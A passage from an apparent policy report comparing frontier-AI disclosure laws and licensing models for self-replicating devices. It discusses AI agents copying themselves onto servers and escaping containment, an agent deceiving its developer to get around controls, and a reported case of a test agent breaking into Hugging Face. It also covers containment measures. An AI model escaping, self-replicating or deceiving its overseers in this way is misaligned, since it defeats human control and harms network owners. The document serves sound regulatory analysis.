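California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This last duty matters for a device that copies itself, because it could escape long before anyone sells it.

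Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An agent could copy itself onto a thousand servers without triggering either provision, as long as it had not yet hurt anyone. The developer would still have to report harm on a catastrophic scale. It would also have to report if the agent had deceived it to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

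Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in July an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test that used an unreleased model. If nobody was physically injured, California's power to demand a report probably depended on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI itself. OpenAI did disclose the breach, but a disclosure law should not have to rely on a developer choosing to do so.

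Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and only large frontier developers face its penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers also have a duty to report, but they can't be fined for failing to do so. The act does protect employees who report serious dangers, and they may be its best source of information, since a company cannot alter what they know.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this prohibition and brought most of the text close to California's. The reporting deadline is stricter than California's, as a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. A new office in the state's financial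 regulator will receive the reports and keep a register of large developers and their owners. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July, made it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, so it may well have California's gap too. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

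Illinois SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but its audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and that the fines match New York's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from disclosure to independent verification.

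That is a real improvement, but an Illinois audit tests only whether developers follow their own plans. Suppose one developer promises to keep every self-copying agent off the internet and breaks the promise once. Another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", and does so. The auditor will find fault with the first and may pass the second, although the second is much more dangerous. An auditor could catch this by also judging whether the plan was good enough, but that would require the same standard that nobody could write for a licence.

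Annual audits may also be too infrequent. In the Palisade experiments, Anthropic's models went from nearly always failing to usually succeeding between two releases nine months apart, and both releases could fall between one audit and the next.

Developers choose and pay their auditors, so somebody has to check the auditors too. Two California bills from 2025 proposed ways to do this. As introduced, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. SB 813, as introduced, had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would help a developer defend itself in injury lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to seek certification, but they may choose the most lenient certifiers unless the attorney general withdraws approval from those that pass bad models.

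### China and the United Kingdom

China mainly regulates services that companies offer to the public. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can inspect the service, ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and suspend the service if the provider breaks the rules and will not correct the problem. The measures give the state much more power over chatbots than any American law does, but they do not apply to research that produces no public service, such as a laboratory's private experiment with a self-copying agent.

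Two other sets of Chinese rules come closer to covering such an experiment. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. An agent that spread through a company's network would probably count as a serious incident, whatever its size. The other set, ethics rules from 2023, applies during research. Institutions must obtain a second review by outside experts before they create new species that could greatly affect human health or the environment, or develop highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is at risk. The new species could include an engineered microbe. These ethics rules are unusual in covering both kinds of replicator, but they rely on institutions to refer their own work for review.

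The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. UK AISI, whose RepliBench tests supplied some of the best evidence on self-replication, has no legal power to demand access to models, so it sees only those that companies agree to show it. British ministers may therefore know a lot about cooperative developers and very little about the rest.

### The bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, shows only one AI act that had become law by August 2026, and it concerns sexual images published without consent.

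In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold and 15-day deadline as California, but it counted any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Twice a year, a federally licensed auditor would examine each developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The auditor would see unredacted records and judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and whether it followed them. An auditor that learned something that overturned an earlier favourable finding would have seven days to tell the government. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of safety, which would give it a strong reason not to be lenient.

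Under the draft's definition of that level, precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The earlier project with $10 billion of expected harm would pass if its expected benefits came to $11 billion. This standard is coherent, but it requires the auditor to estimate two very uncertain numbers, and the developer will supply most of the evidence for the expected benefits. Much of the benefit may also go to the developer and its customers, while the harm could fall on anyone.

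The draft also barred every level of government from regulating a company's activity using information the company had given the federal AI standards centre about it. Such promises encourage candour, but this one was in tension with the centre's duty to refer audit findings to the attorney general, who could seek up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and put its safety rules in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July. The bill shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit of compliance. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verifier to assess their precautions at least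 every six months.

Under the bill, a large developer must file a statement of who owns the company and pay a fee before it builds or runs a frontier model. The clause gives officials no grounds to refuse a complete statement, so this is registration rather than licensing. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A developer that has spent $1 billion could decide to pay that to keep its ownership secret, if it were willing to accept the publicity when it was found out.

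The bill has run into some difficulty. Saxena reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. The main dispute is over state laws. For three years, the June draft would have displaced state rules on how developers build models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, called that period "a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would still bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would preserve stronger state laws, but had not released the full text.

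According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her revision would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in November, which should help her. But unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so she would have to reintroduce hers.

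### The regimes compared

The table leaves out general criminal law, which applies everywhere, except where a regime relies on it.

| Regime | Who is covered | What to report, and how fast | Who may inspect | Power to stop development | Maximum penalty | Prosecution of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Crossing the threshold: two weeks. Serious incidents: without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission and its experts | No express power; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
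| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Risks of internal use: about every three months | No routine inspector | No | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Incidents: 72 hours | No routine inspector; a state office receives reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
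| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Incidents: 72 hours | A private auditor, every year from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| China | Public AI services; network operators | Influential services: assessment and filing. Serious network incidents: usually four hours | The internet regulator and other agencies | They can suspend a public service | ¥10 million under the Cybersecurity Law | Fines for responsible staff; prosecution under general criminal law |
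| United Kingdom | Nobody, under any frontier AI statute | Nothing specific to frontier AI | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | No | None | Only under general criminal law |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, not law) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three sizes | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | A yearly auditor; a licensed verifier for the very largest | An emergency power to suspend or limit models | $1 million per violation per day | Reporting failures carry civil penalties only |

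### What the authorities would learn about the device

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is using 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train an AI agent. The agent will manage computer networks, and it can copy itself to a new machine when an old one fails. The company plans to sell the agent in Europe and America.

The Commission would hear first, because the company must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. The company may know this before training begins. The notice would show that a large model was coming, but not necessarily that it could copy itself. California would have the company's general safety framework. About three months after engineers started using the agent internally, the state might also receive a summary that mentioned self-copying, if the company had identified this as a catastrophic risk. From January 2027, New York would know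 who owned the company. An Illinois auditor could ask harder questions, but not before 2028. The company could choose whether to tell the British government and, under the June executive order, the American government.

Now suppose that the agent escapes on day 0 and doubles daily, and that the company notices on day 10, which is the median for intrusions. If it waits until each deadline to report, it will report:

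- on day 11 under a 24-hour rule, when there are 2,048 copies;
- on day 13 under a 72-hour rule, when there are 8,192;
- on day 15 under the five-day deadline in the EU's code, when there are 32,768;
- on day 25 under California's 15-day rule, when there are about 34 million.

The clean-up crew in the earlier example had to start by day 17, so for this device, whether the reporting deadline is 72 hours or 15 days decides whether the report can still be of use. This calculation is generous to California because it assumes that the escape counts as an incident at all.

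A small laboratory would be much harder to detect. One with 20 staff and $5 million in revenue might adapt an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the model that copied its own weights in the Palisade experiments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If the original developer used 20 trillion tokens, training took 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²), or about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American threshold.

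Neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would cover the laboratory. In the EU, someone who adapts another company's model generally becomes its provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing used for the original, and this laboratory would use far less. The Commission can designate smaller models as systemic risks, but only if it knows about them. China's rules on public services have no such size test, so they would apply if the laboratory launched an influential service there.

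A person with a rented server can be even less well known. These regimes mostly require reports from builders whom officials could already identify from news coverage. None requires someone who downloads a model, gives it tools and tests it privately to tell anyone. If the agent then escapes, that triggers no reporting deadline, except perhaps under China's network rules.

Revenue tests can also exempt well-funded laboratories. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would not count as a large developer in any of the three states or under the FRONTIER Act if it had no affiliates with revenue. It would have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework or be audited. The June draft would not have covered it at all, since it applied only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue. Legislators chose these tests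 to spare start-ups, which is reasonable, but a laboratory's revenue is a poor guide to what it is building.

The American laws and the EU Act do not cover a microbe or molecular assembler unless someone uses a frontier AI model to make it. But Britain's rules on genetically modified microbes show that notification can reach small builders. Anyone who plans to work with such microbes in a contained facility must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before first using the premises. The more dangerous classes of work also need its consent. The duty depends on the work being done, so even a laboratory with no revenue must notify. An AI law could similarly require notice from anyone who deliberately tests whether an agent can replicate. Honest small laboratories would probably comply, and officials would at least know where to find them.

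### Whether disclosure only records the accident

Critics object that if the state can demand reports but cannot stop a project, it will end up with a detailed record of an accident it could not prevent. This is a serious problem in California, New York and Illinois, where a developer can disclose that its agent is able to break into servers and still release it the next day, if the developer's own published framework allows this.

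Such reports are still useful despite this objection. A warning within 72 hours lets other companies disconnect machines and repair the flaw that the device exploits, even if nobody has authority over the developer. A developer may also fix a problem to avoid having to publish an alarming test result.

The EU is a good test of the rest of the objection because the Commission can evaluate and restrict AI systems as well as read reports about them. Suppose a company sells access to an agent that runs on its own servers, and the Commission's experts discover that the agent can copy itself out through a customer's account. The Commission can order the company to restrict or withdraw the agent and fine it heavily if it refuses. Nobody else has the weights, so switching off access removes most of the danger. In this case, disclosure leads to an evaluation and then to a restriction that prevents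 the accident.

The same power is much less effective if the company has already published the weights. The Commission can make the company take down its own copy, but the people who downloaded the model will keep theirs, and a recall notice won't stop a copy that is running on a stolen server.

It helps least when an agent escapes from an internal test. There is no product to withdraw, and the company could argue that the Act's exemption for development applies. If the company lost that argument, the procedure would still take time. Even if the Commission began on day 0 and allowed one week for the company to answer questions, one for the evaluation and one to discuss remedies, it would not act until day 21. If the agent's copies doubled daily, they would number about two million by then.

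However, three weeks is fast enough if the warning comes before the escape. RepliBench scores rose over two years, so regulators with access to such results would have had plenty of time to ask for better containment. The EU can therefore act in time when tests give early warning and the developer still controls the weights. The objection still holds when a device escapes without warning. That case would require an emergency order or a rule that kept the device contained from the start.

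Some supporters of disclosure seem to accept this. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the same name. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reports and a power to halt the deployment of such models. But the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so its emergency power would not cover the 27-billion-parameter agent on a rented server.

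## The view that building should need a licence

Supporters of licensing want a rule that applies before anything escapes. A disclosure law would let the company with the self-copying network agent continue unless officials found a reason to stop it, whereas a licensing law would make it wait until it had shown officials that the next step was safe. Both laws might rely on the same tests and experts. But when the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be for a new kind of device, the project could continue only under the disclosure law.

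Supporters of licensing think that the builder of a device nobody can recall should have to produce evidence of safety before each step that could release it. For most products, it makes sense to let the project continue without such evidence.

How much delay this justifies depends on how likely a dangerous fault is. Suppose a year of testing would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits and would catch 90% of the faults that could let the device escape, and suppose an escape would do $10 trillion of harm. If the chance of such a fault is 1 in 1,000, testing prevents an average of $9 billion in harm, well above its cost. At about 1 in 9,000 it breaks even, and at one in a million it prevents only $9 million in harm, far less than it costs. Nobody has good data on these odds for a new device, and supporters of licensing think the builder should gather it, since the builder knows the device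 best and stands to profit from it. That is a good argument for licensing devices whose odds might plausibly be bad, but a weak reason to license everything that can copy itself.

### Nuclear power stations

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may own or run a commercial reactor without a federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues these licences, and under its traditional procedure a company applies twice.

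To get a construction permit, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis of the design and the site. It may leave some safety questions open if it sets out the research that will answer them before the plant is finished. To get an operating licence, it submits a final analysis, and the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that running the plant will not endanger the public. This standard is demanding but does not require proof that nothing can go wrong.

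The operators at the controls of a nuclear plant also need personal licences, which they earn by passing a written examination, a practical test and medical checks. Anyone who holds more than small amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium must keep records of it, count it periodically and report a loss or theft within an hour of discovering it. The NRC stations inspectors at operating plants, and they may go wherever they need to without warning.

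When building and operating need separate licences, officials can decide the second application using what the company learned during construction, but the company can spend a large sum before it knows whether it may operate. The Shoreham station on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never ran commercially, because the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan and the owner eventually agreed to close it. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence to build and operate, under which the company must still pass a list of agreed inspections and tests before it loads any fuel.

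Fuel accounting works because a reactor cannot run without a scarce material that few people can make. The nearest equivalent for a microbe is sugar and warmth, and for an AI agent it is a powerful computer, which is much easier to rent than enriched uranium is to buy. For most self-replicating devices, the accounts would therefore have to cover the copies rather than the fuel.

### Dangerous pathogens and toxins

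In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax at an army laboratory. Congress responded to the attacks in 2002 by strengthening the select agent rules, which control several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, the Ebola virus and ricin.

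An institution must register before it possesses a listed agent, whoever pays for the work. Its certificate lasts up to three years and covers particular agents, rooms and people. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and the law excludes fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions, among others. The institution must appoint a responsible official who has the authority to enforce the rules and inspects the laboratories at least once a year. If an agent goes missing or escapes, the institution must tell the government immediately and send a full report within seven days. Some experiments need separate approval, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

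These rules make each party's responsibilities clear. The scientist must pass the check and follow the procedures, the institution must provide secure rooms and training, and the responsible official must answer for safety. A licence for other self-replicating devices could divide responsibility in almost the same way.

The list would be harder to copy. It works well for organisms that doctors already know, but it may not cover an engineered microbe that isn't descended from any listed organism, however dangerous that microbe is. A list of named AI agents would go out of date with every new release.

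### Experiments that make pathogens worse

Another approach is to regulate what the researcher is trying to do. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or infecting a new host. The US government has mostly controlled them through its research grants, and its rules are changing.

A 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences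 Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

The new policy withholds federal money from research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it to evade a vaccine or drug, and recreating an extinct one. The policy also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the work.

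If an experiment only might produce one of these outcomes, it can still get money after review:

- The lead scientist must assess the project and attest in writing to the result. If the work later turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must halt it at once and report it within 24 hours.
- The institution must set up a committee of at least five experts and name a contact who certifies that applications are truthful.
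- A single independent body reviews the risks and benefits, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists attested that their work was not risky.

A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, and the suspension continues until the guidance is published and the review body exists. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In it, the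 epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, warns that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict.

Lipsitch has a point. Whether an experiment gets a review or a refusal depends on whether its risk of producing a dangerous outcome is "substantial", but scientists often do experiments because they do not know the outcome. A licensing law that regulates by result will always have this problem, though worked examples and quick, binding answers for anyone who asks in advance can reduce it.

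The policy's other weakness is that, like the NIH guidelines after Asilomar, it depends on grants. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report risky work that others pay for, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The 2025 order had called for a plan to control privately funded work, with any necessary legislation drafted by November of that year. The 2026 policy still leaves this for a working group to explore, and states that stopping all such research would take a new statute. The select agent rules avoid this gap by applying to anyone who possesses a listed agent, and a licence for self-replicating devices should also apply regardless of funding.

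### Rules written for self-replicating machines

Nanotechnologists began designing rules for self-replicating machines decades before anyone could build one. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed a "limited assembler", a molecular machine that makes only approved products and cannot copy itself. A chapter published by the Foresight Institute develops this into a system of regulation in which experimental devices would stay in sealed laboratories. Once a device passed inspection, anyone could make it cheaply with a limited assembler, so the public would have little reason to break the rules.

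Researchers could build whatever they liked inside the sealed laboratories, even something deliberately dangerous, because only information would ever come out. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times the size of a device a thousandth of a millimetre across. For a person 1.7 metres tall, the equivalent wall would be 17 kilometres thick. Researchers could also work remotely, so a developer in Texas could run experiments in a laboratory in Maine that kept the work secret from competitors. The chapter argues for this freedom on the grounds that if rules are so tight that people must break them to get anything done, the work moves underground.

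This plan suits molecular machines better than software. An AI agent consists entirely of information, so a laboratory that lets information out can let the agent out. A laboratory for AI agents would also have to restrict the results it releases, perhaps to test scores that an inspector could check. Microbes pose a similar problem, because someone with the right equipment could rebuild a microbe from its genetic sequence.

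The Foresight guidelines, voluntary rules published from 2000 onward, turned similar ideas into design requirements. The central requirement is that a replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To ensure this, designers should make it depend on an outside input, as in the "vitamin" and broadcast designs. They should also build in limits such as an expiry date, and keep a record of each replication. If the device has to carry its own blueprint, they should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it and the device cannot evolve.

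The standard for microbes illustrates how reliable such a dependence has to be. Under the NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar, no more than 1 in 100 million specially weakened bacteria should be able to keep the added DNA going outside laboratory conditions. A litre of dense bacterial culture contains about a trillion cells, so about 10,000 of them might still pass on the DNA. Adding a second, equally reliable dependence that failed independently would reduce the expected number to one cell in every 10,000 litres. This adds far more safety than any plausible improvement to the first dependence, so a regulator should probably insist on two.

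Software needs a different kind of limit, because anyone who has an agent's files can delete an expiry date from its code. A stronger design would encrypt the agent's weights, and a server controlled by the builder would release the key only to approved machines. A stolen copy would then be useless without the key. But this offers no protection once the builder publishes the weights, or once an agent on an approved machine copies them after decryption.

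### Whether replication is the right thing to license

A legislature that requires a licence has to define what the licence covers. It therefore has to choose between Merkle's view that replication is the property to regulate and the objection, made in the post about two desktop factories, that replication is a poor measure of risk.

A definition covering everything that copies itself would include software installers, backup programs and baker's yeast, but one limited to machines whose purpose is to copy themselves would miss most AI agents and the full desktop factory. A model that is good enough at managing computers can copy itself without being designed to, and the open-weight model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments was an ordinary general-purpose one.

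Under a better definition, a device would need a licence if it could both copy itself and obtain what it needs to do so without its operator's help. Yeast would not need a licence because it is harmless, so the law would also need a list of exemptions for familiar organisms and programs, and a separate list of precursors. The select agent rules already do something similar by covering genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, even when nobody has made the virus.

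This definition still has a drawback, because somebody has to test whether an AI agent can obtain its own computers, and the test is itself risky. Builders would therefore need permission for the test as well as for the finished device.

### A licence in five stages

A licensing scheme could require a notice at the design stage and add requirements as the device moved closer to release. The table sets out one version.

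| Stage | What each individual owes | What the institution owes | Evidence | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Honest answers about what the device could do | Notice to the regulator; a named responsible official | An analysis of what the device needs to copy itself and how it could escape | Nobody, unless the work uses a listed precursor |
| Sealed prototype | A background check; work only in a registered laboratory | A sealed laboratory; a log of every copy of the design or weights | Attempts by outsiders to break the seal, with copying disabled | The institution's safety committee or the regulator |
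| First replication | A personal licence; a duty to stop the test if the count of copies is wrong | An inspector on site; an alarm that tells the regulator directly | Trials in which copying stops when the operator cuts off a necessary input | The regulator, once an independent laboratory has repeated the trials |
| Field trial | Readiness to shut the trial down at any hour | A limit on the number of copies; money for a clean-up crew | Timed drills in finding and removing copies | The regulator, or the owner of any land or network that the trial uses |
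| Sale | A duty to report faults and to leave the safety limits in place | Records of where copies are; a way to cut off their supplies | Field-trial results; attempts by outsiders to remove the limits | The regulator, which may also withdraw the licence later |

The responsible official could stop the project at any stage, and the institution could not dismiss the official for doing so. If the regulator refused permission, the builder could appeal to a court, but the device would stay where it was until the court decided.

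At the design stage, the company with the network agent would tell the regulator that the agent will copy itself only after receiving a key from the company's server. The regulator could not object, but would now know about the project. An AI company may not know at this stage what its model will be able to do, because abilities emerge during training, so it would have to train the model under sealed conditions and test it at intervals.

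At the sealed prototype stage, the company keeps the model on computers with no internet connection, and hired hackers try to get it out. The company then asks the regulator for permission to let the model copy itself from one sealed machine to another, and the regulator has to decide how much testing is enough. If the chance of an escape were 1 in 1,000 per trial, the company would have about a 5% chance of running 3,000 trials without seeing one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). So 3,000 trials without an escape give reasonable confidence that the risk per trial is below 1 in 1,000. Those trials would take two and a half days if each lasted an hour and the company ran them on 50 sealed sets of computers. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million trials and nearly seven years on the same computers.

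Testing alone cannot prove very high levels of safety, at least when trials are slow. Engineers can demonstrate greater safety by combining barriers. If each of two barriers fails once in 1,000 trials, and their failures are independent, both will fail only once in a million trials. But the failures may not be independent, especially if an intelligent agent is looking for a way out. The regulator should therefore want barriers that work on different principles, such as a missing network cable and an encrypted weight file.

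Tests can also look more thorough than they are. For about a decade, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground sent out anthrax samples that it believed it had killed with radiation, but some spores were still alive. It tested too little of each sample to detect survivors reliably. Dugway was a registered laboratory with vetted staff and still made this mistake repeatedly, so an independent laboratory should repeat the trials before the first replication.

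The regulator can calculate a limit on the number of copies in the field trial. As in the earlier example, suppose the copies double daily and the clean-up crew must start while there are fewer than 200,000. If the company takes ten days to notice an escape and the crew takes three more to start, the number of copies will have multiplied by 8,192. Even if every copy in the trial escaped, 24 copies would grow to only 196,608 in that time, but 25 would grow to 204,800, so the limit is 24. Better alarms that reduced the thirteen days to three would let the company safely use 24,999 copies. A company that wants a bigger trial therefore has a strong reason to pay for faster detection.

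At the sale stage, the company would probably get permission to run the agent on its own servers for customers, but not to publish the weights, because a buyer could remove the limits and nobody could withdraw the copies.

A lone builder could design a device at home but would need a registered laboratory for everything after that. Remote laboratories of the kind Drexler imagined would make this affordable, because hundreds of small developers could share one sealed facility.

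### Two Senate bills that stop short of a licence

Two bills in the US Senate would make developers submit their models to the government before release. Neither would let the government refuse.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is a US Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It covers systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that failed to comply could not lawfully release their systems and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

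The bill sets no pass mark. A company that cooperated with the tests could release its agent the next day, even if the agent had copied itself out of every test environment. Within 360 days, however, the Energy Secretary would have to report to Congress on what the tests had found, including about self-replication, and recommend standards and licensing requirements. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to turn into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new money, so the department would have to fund its testing programme from its existing budget.

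Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, in July 2026. It would require a company to enter a frontier model in a public register and give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) describes the bill as establishing mandatory secure testing, but the text makes only access mandatory. The NSA would share security guidance, which the company could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". It notes that the company would not have to wait for the NSA to finish its tests before releasing the model.

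Warner's bill has the better definition. It covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A new board of officials and outside experts would write the tests. Since the bill has no threshold for computing or revenue, it could cover the small laboratory with a 27-billion-parameter agent, which falls below S. 2938's computing threshold by a factor of about thirty. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition under S. 2938, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it. However, S. 2938 uses a count of operations that developers can make for themselves, whereas under Warner's bill they might not know whether they were covered until the board had written its tests.

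Warner's bill would fine a company that withholds access at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. At that minimum, a year of fines is less than 2% of annual revenue for the company with $2 billion, and more than seven years' revenue for the laboratory with $5 million. The bill sets no fine for failing to register. Before enforcing the fine for withholding access, the Attorney General must give the company seven days to withdraw the model and grant access.

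The main controls in both bills apply at release. S. 2938 lets the department ask for materials once a developer has taken steps to start training, but a company could use a self-copying agent internally for months without breaching either bill's rule on release. Under the five-stage scheme, the government could refuse permission well before release. Another Senate bill, S. 5493, proposes a licensing department.

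Neither S. 2938 nor S. 5061 seems likely to pass soon. *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter, shows no progress on that bill since the Senate sent it to committee in September 2025. King & Spalding thought Warner's bill, S. 5061, was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in January.

### Captured regulators

A regulator that works with the same few companies for years may start to protect them, which economists call regulatory capture. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress thought these jobs conflicted, so it split the agency and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to do the regulating.

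The separation helped but did not solve the problem. In 2001 NRC staff suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had cracks in the nozzles on top of its pressure vessel. They drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of the year, but let the owner run it until mid-February. When workers examined the vessel, they found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

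Nobody was hurt. The case can be used to argue for or against licensing. The licensing system gave officials the power to close the plant, and they chose not to use it in time. But the system also had an independent investigator, who found out why and published the findings. Without the NRC, the owner alone would have decided whether to close the plant.

The biological rules have a similar conflict of interest, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps to run the select agent programme and also has laboratories that the programme regulates. In 2014 CDC staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax by sending less secure laboratories bacteria that they wrongly thought were dead. The Department of Agriculture now leads inspections of CDC laboratories, which is a sensible precaution. The same reasoning suggests that a department with its own AI programme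 should not be the only one to license AI, which counts somewhat against giving the job to the Department of Energy or the NSA.

AI regulators would be especially vulnerable to industry influence because a handful of companies employ most of the experts. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries and might be good at writing tests. But its members would have a strong incentive to keep their own projects moving, so the power to refuse a licence should probably stay with officials who do not depend on the companies for their budget or their next job.

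### Delay, and who can afford to apply

The evidence on delay counts more strongly against licensing. The American company NuScale applied to the NRC at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor design. It says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application. The NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, about three and a half years after accepting the application, and the NRC formally certified the design in early 2023. By then the company had moved on to a more powerful version, which needed another review.

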